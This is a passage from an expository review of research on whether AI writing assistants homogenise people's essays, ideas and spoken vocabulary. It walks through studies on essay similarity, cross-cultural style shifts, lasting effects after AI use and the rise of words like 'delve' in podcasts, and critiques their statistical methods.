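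Every essay in a group can improve while the essays become more alike. For example, three students might write about the congestion charge, first alone and then with a chatbot that suggests the same two good points to each of them: spending the revenue on transport and exempting disabled drivers.

| Student | Points made alone | Mark | Points made with the chatbot | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean air, faster buses | 58 | Clean air, faster buses, revenue, exemptions | 66 |
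| B | Cost to commuters, lost trade | 62 | Cost to commuters, lost trade, revenue, exemptions | 70 |
| C | Clean air, safer cycling | 66 | Clean air, safer cycling, revenue, exemptions | 73 |

Each pair's similarity score is the number of points they share divided by the number of different points they make between them. Without the chatbot, the three pairs score 0, 1/3 and 0, an average of 0.11. With the chatbot, they score 2/6, 3/5 and 2/6, an average of 0.42. All the marks rose, and the average similarity almost quadrupled.

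The three essays have not lost any ideas, though, and together they now contain seven different points instead of five. If the chatbot's points had replaced each student's second point, average similarity would be 0.67 and only four different points would remain. A study should therefore report the number of different points as well as the average similarity.

### Texts written with an assistant

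In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) reported changes in both style and ideas. They hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays without AI help, a third with suggestions from GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. A language model then summarised each essay as a list of about seven key points.

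The key points of essays on the same topic had an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided essays, by about 8%. They also contained fewer distinct ideas. At one threshold for counting two points as the same, 88% of the points in the InstructGPT essays were distinct, compared with 94% in the unaided essays.

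Both models supplied about a third of the text, so the amount of help does not explain the difference between them. InstructGPT's suggestions varied less. Its result is more relevant to later chatbots, which have also been trained on human feedback. Padmakumar and He also analyzed the words that people typed themselves, and found that writers repeated common phrases no more often with an assistant than without one. This suggests that the convergence came from the inserted text. But these writers still had the assistant available, so the study did not test how they would write after losing access to it.

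Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found the same pattern as in the three-student example. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Stories by people who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning suitability for the audience and for publication, than stories by people who wrote alone. The writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

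The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others rose by 0.9 points when writers could request one idea and by 0.7 when they could request five. Doshi and Hauser compare this with the 8.1 points separating the least and most typical of the 95 unaided stories. In a sample of that size, the range usually covers about five standard deviations, so the increase was roughly half a standard deviation, which is too large to dismiss but still leaves the stories far from identical.

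A writer who sees only her own draft can judge whether it is good, but can't easily tell whether it resembles what other people are writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a study by Moon and colleagues in which users often did not realise that their essays were converging.

#### Indian and American writers

An assistant could also make texts more alike by making one group of people write more like another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which often suggested pizza or sushi as the food and Christmas as the festival.

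The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which group's writing changed. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts by Indians who had AI with texts by Americans who did not, and then the reverse. AI moved Indian texts toward unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved American texts toward unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12).

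The direction of the shift is plausible given the suggestions, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it. Indian participants took 53% of their text from the assistant and Americans took 42%, so Indian texts might have changed more because they contained more AI text. The emails are better evidence that the change wasn't limited to mentions of pizza and Christmas. A computer model trained to guess the writer's country was right for 83% of the unaided emails but only 60% of the assisted ones. Guessing "India" for every assisted email would have been right 55% of the time, only slightly less often than the model, so those emails retained little trace of the writer's country.

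#### Counting pairs as if they were people

Similarity scores can make a small study look very large, because each text is compared with every other. If 24 people each write one text on a topic, they produce 276 pairs. The cross-cultural comparison in Agarwal and colleagues' study used 6,960 similarity scores from 118 people, and the test treated every score as a separate observation. The scores aren't independent, though, because one unusual essay lowers every score it is part of. The reported *t* of 17.89 therefore greatly exaggerates the certainty of the result. The effect sizes also aren't comparable with others in this field, because they use the spread between pairs instead of the spread between people.

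*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) avoids this problem. Its preregistered analysis removes one participant at a time, recalculates the average similarity, and uses the size of the changes to estimate the uncertainty. AI still made people's submissions significantly more alike, whether or not the researchers rewarded originality. But among people with AI in one of the studies, those rewarded for originality produced more varied work on six of seven embedding measures.

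The AI's first drafts were also 43% more alike than the texts people submitted, according to the embedding measures. People evidently rewrote a good deal, so comparing raw chatbot output would overstate how alike assisted texts are. The stage at which people contribute may matter too, but *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments rarely varied this.

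### Ideas and words after the assistant is gone

The best evidence on whether people's work stays similar after they stop using an assistant comes from tasks other than essay writing. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,100 people. In the first, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers. For the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and a control group saw nothing. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone thought of uses for a new object without help.

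People who had seen ideas did not differ significantly from the control group on this final object. Those who had seen strategies gave less original ideas (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more similar to one another (p = 0.017). Kumar and colleagues report p-values instead of effect sizes, but with about 153 people per group, both p-values correspond to differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment could not reliably detect smaller differences, so it may have missed a modest lasting effect of seeing ideas.

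Kumar and colleagues also report that ideas from different people in the strategies group remained more alike. They estimated this by drawing seven ideas at random 150 times, so the same ideas appear in many draws and the number of draws is a poor guide to how certain the result is. The strategies came from a standard brainstorming checklist. People who have just used a checklist on three objects will probably use it on a fourth, and a teacher who handed it out on paper might have had the same effect. The experiment cannot show that AI was responsible because it had no group that received the checklist without AI.

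The second experiment tested problem-solving. Its 640 participants looked for a word that goes with three others, as "book" goes with shelf, log and worm. After practising with hints from the model, people working alone had a success rate 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group's (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6), a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations for a single puzzle. People who had been given the answers showed no significant drop. Bastani and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where only the tutor that gave hints was harmless. The hints in the word puzzles were long lists of associations, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that reading them may have tired people.

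#### A month after five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed participants for much longer but studied only 61 students. For five days, 31 of them did creative tasks with ChatGPT and 30 did the same tasks without it. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days, and again a month later. The table gives the average similarity of their answers in the object-uses task.

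| Group | Day 1, alone | Day 6, ChatGPT for one group | Day 7, alone | Day 30, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Control | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Most of the extra similarity disappeared when students no longer had ChatGPT. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "homogeneity persists" is based on the remaining gap of 0.06 on day 30. That gap comes from a single object, a sponge, and the control group's average had varied between 0.30 and 0.48 from one object to another. The gap was also twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is odd because an effect of five days' practice should fade. Students may have used ChatGPT in between, or even for the follow-up, which was a survey and not a laboratory session.

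The length of the answers may also matter, because longer lists have more chances to overlap. On day 30 the ChatGPT group listed uses in 5.4 categories on average, compared with 4.3 for the control group. The reporting is also inconsistent, since the text reports no significant differences in unaided creativity, but one table shows that the ChatGPT group scored higher on the novelty of its day-30 ideas (p = 0.038).

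Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study, and their results partly contradict each other. Kumar and colleagues detected no increase in similarity a few minutes after people had seen AI ideas, but the smaller study reported one after a month. People may keep having more similar ideas after they stop using AI, but the evidence for this is weak.

#### Picking up a word from a chatbot

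The evidence is much firmer for single words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which word the chatbot used. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

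When people only had to choose the better label for an object, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's word, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the test came only minutes after they had talked with the chatbot, and according to Yakura and colleagues, people pick up words from human partners to about the same extent. A small preference for a word like "mug" is also a much smaller change than writing a similar essay.

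Some convergence would be welcome. People who practised cover letters with Lira and colleagues' AI tool probably wrote more alike the next day, because they had learned the same five principles. Thousands of people wrote those next-day letters without help, so the letters would be a good place to look for lasting similarity in real writing. Researchers would need to check whether the letters shared only a layout or also what the applicants chose to say about themselves.

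### Chatbot words in papers and podcasts

Experiments this short can't show whether years of chatbot use have changed how people express themselves. Researchers have looked for signs of this in words that chatbots overuse. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) cites several studies that found sudden rises in "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" in academic writing after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These rises are good evidence that the texts changed but almost no evidence that the writers did, because a scientist who pastes in an abstract polished by a chatbot may never use "delve" herself.

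Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in 360,445 recorded academic talks. But speakers often read talks from a script, which a chatbot may have drafted, so the researchers turned to podcasts. They kept 824,634 episodes in which at least two speakers took turns and a computer model classified the speech as spontaneous based on how it sounded.

#### How to build a comparison series

A word's frequency before and after ChatGPT is not enough, since "delve" might have become more common anyway. Yakura and colleagues estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words:

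1. They had GPT models edit texts written by people, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions.
2. For a word such as "delve", they looked for comparison words that the models neither overused nor avoided. They left out its 20 closest relatives in meaning, because "explore" might fall as "delve" rises.
3. They kept the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT.
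4. They weighted these words so that the mixture matched the path of "delve" as closely as possible, then followed the same mixture after the release.

Suppose "delve" appeared in 4% of episodes before the release, and the average of two other words, found in 3% and 5% of episodes, matched it well. Later those two words appear in 3.2% and 5% of episodes, so the expected figure for "delve" is 4.1%. If "delve" appears in 5.9%, it is 44% above its comparison series.

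They found an increase of that size in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. To check that the method doesn't produce such gaps by itself, they repeated it with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve". None of these words departed from its own comparison series as strongly as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 0.010. Of the 36 words that the models overused most, 28 rose and 8 fell.

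Anderson and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while their synonyms hardly changed. The individual words moved in different directions. "Boast" more than doubled, "crucial" fell by a quarter, and "delve" rose from roughly 31 uses to 50, which was not statistically significant. The study took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after ChatGPT, but Lex Fridman's episodes grew much longer. His podcast supplied about 21% of the words before and 31% after, so part of the change could reflect who was talking.

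#### Other reasons for the same rise

Scripts could still explain the increase, because the model that classified podcasts as spontaneous was only about 90% accurate. If a tenth of the episodes Yakura and colleagues kept were scripted, and "delve" was once equally common in scripted and spontaneous episodes, the word would need to have become more than five times as common in the scripted ones to produce the whole 44% increase. This seems unlikely, but not impossible given how sharply the word rose in academic writing. Even in an unscripted conversation, a host may read out an introduction or a question that a chatbot wrote, and this text is counted as the host's own words, just as hidden AI use is in control groups.

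Words also go in and out of fashion. The comparison series accounts for a trend that was already under way, but not for one that started by chance in the same months. Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis for 28 earlier dates and found no comparable change in the words that the models overuse most, which makes an ordinary fashion less likely. Changes in subject matter are harder to rule out for some words. "Align" rose significantly in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, but people on technology podcasts now often discuss how to align AI with human values. Hosts also add to the count of "delve" when they joke that it is a sign of AI writing.

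Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its comparison series, by 15% in science podcasts and 30% in business ones. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Speakers dropped the habit within a year or two, once it became embarrassing, so it was not a deep change in how they use language. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

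The cleanest test would compare conversations recorded before and after ChatGPT's release, with the same speakers answering questions they had not seen in advance on subjects unrelated to AI. Among the categories studied, sports podcasts come closest because they are unusually spontaneous. "Delve" was slightly less common in them than expected (−7%), though sports commentators may have had little use for the word anyway.

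Researchers would also need to know how much each speaker uses AI, because someone who has never opened a chatbot can pick up "delve" from a colleague or from articles that other people wrote with ChatGPT. That would be an effect of ChatGPT on the language rather than of a writing assistant on its user.

### Shared words and shared arguments

Even a lasting change in vocabulary would not show that people think more alike. Consider three sentences about the congestion charge:

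- The charge is fair to low-paid workers because most of them take the bus.
- The charge is unfair to low-paid workers because most of them start before the first bus.
- People on small wages rarely drive into town, so they would not pay.

The second sentence contains 12 of the first sentence's 14 words, in the same order, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The first and third make nearly the same argument but have no words in common. Rouge-L would therefore get both comparisons wrong. Embeddings would probably do better on the third sentence, but they mostly reflect a text's topic and can place a claim very close to its denial.

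Padmakumar and He's count of distinct key points comes closer to measuring arguments. But a language model wrote the summaries and may have described different points in the same stock phrases. Human readers who did not know which essays involved AI could instead list each essay's claims and reasons, which would be slow but feasible for 300 short essays.

Words can also change while the subjects people write about stay the same. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) compares students' essays for an online course before and after ChatGPT. Mentions of chatbots tripled, while "classification", a term from older kinds of AI, became a quarter as common. The broader topics did not change meaningfully. Some of the new vocabulary reflects new things to write about. A stable list of topics doesn't rule out a change in thinking, since students may discuss privacy as often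 as before but now all make the same argument about it.

The best evidence that assistants affect ideas as well as words comes from people who were still using one. Bhat and colleagues, for example, found that suggested topics turned up in text that writers typed themselves. To find out whether ideas picked up from an assistant persist, researchers could randomise arguments as Yakura and colleagues randomised synonyms. One group of students would write about congestion charging with an assistant that always reasoned from fairness, and another with an assistant that reasoned from efficiency in similar vocabulary. A month later, all the students would write alone about a different policy, such as a tax on plastic bags, and readers who did not know which assistant each student had used would record which kind of reason each essay relied on. If students still favoured the kind of reason their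 assistant had used, they would have kept a way of arguing and not just its vocabulary.
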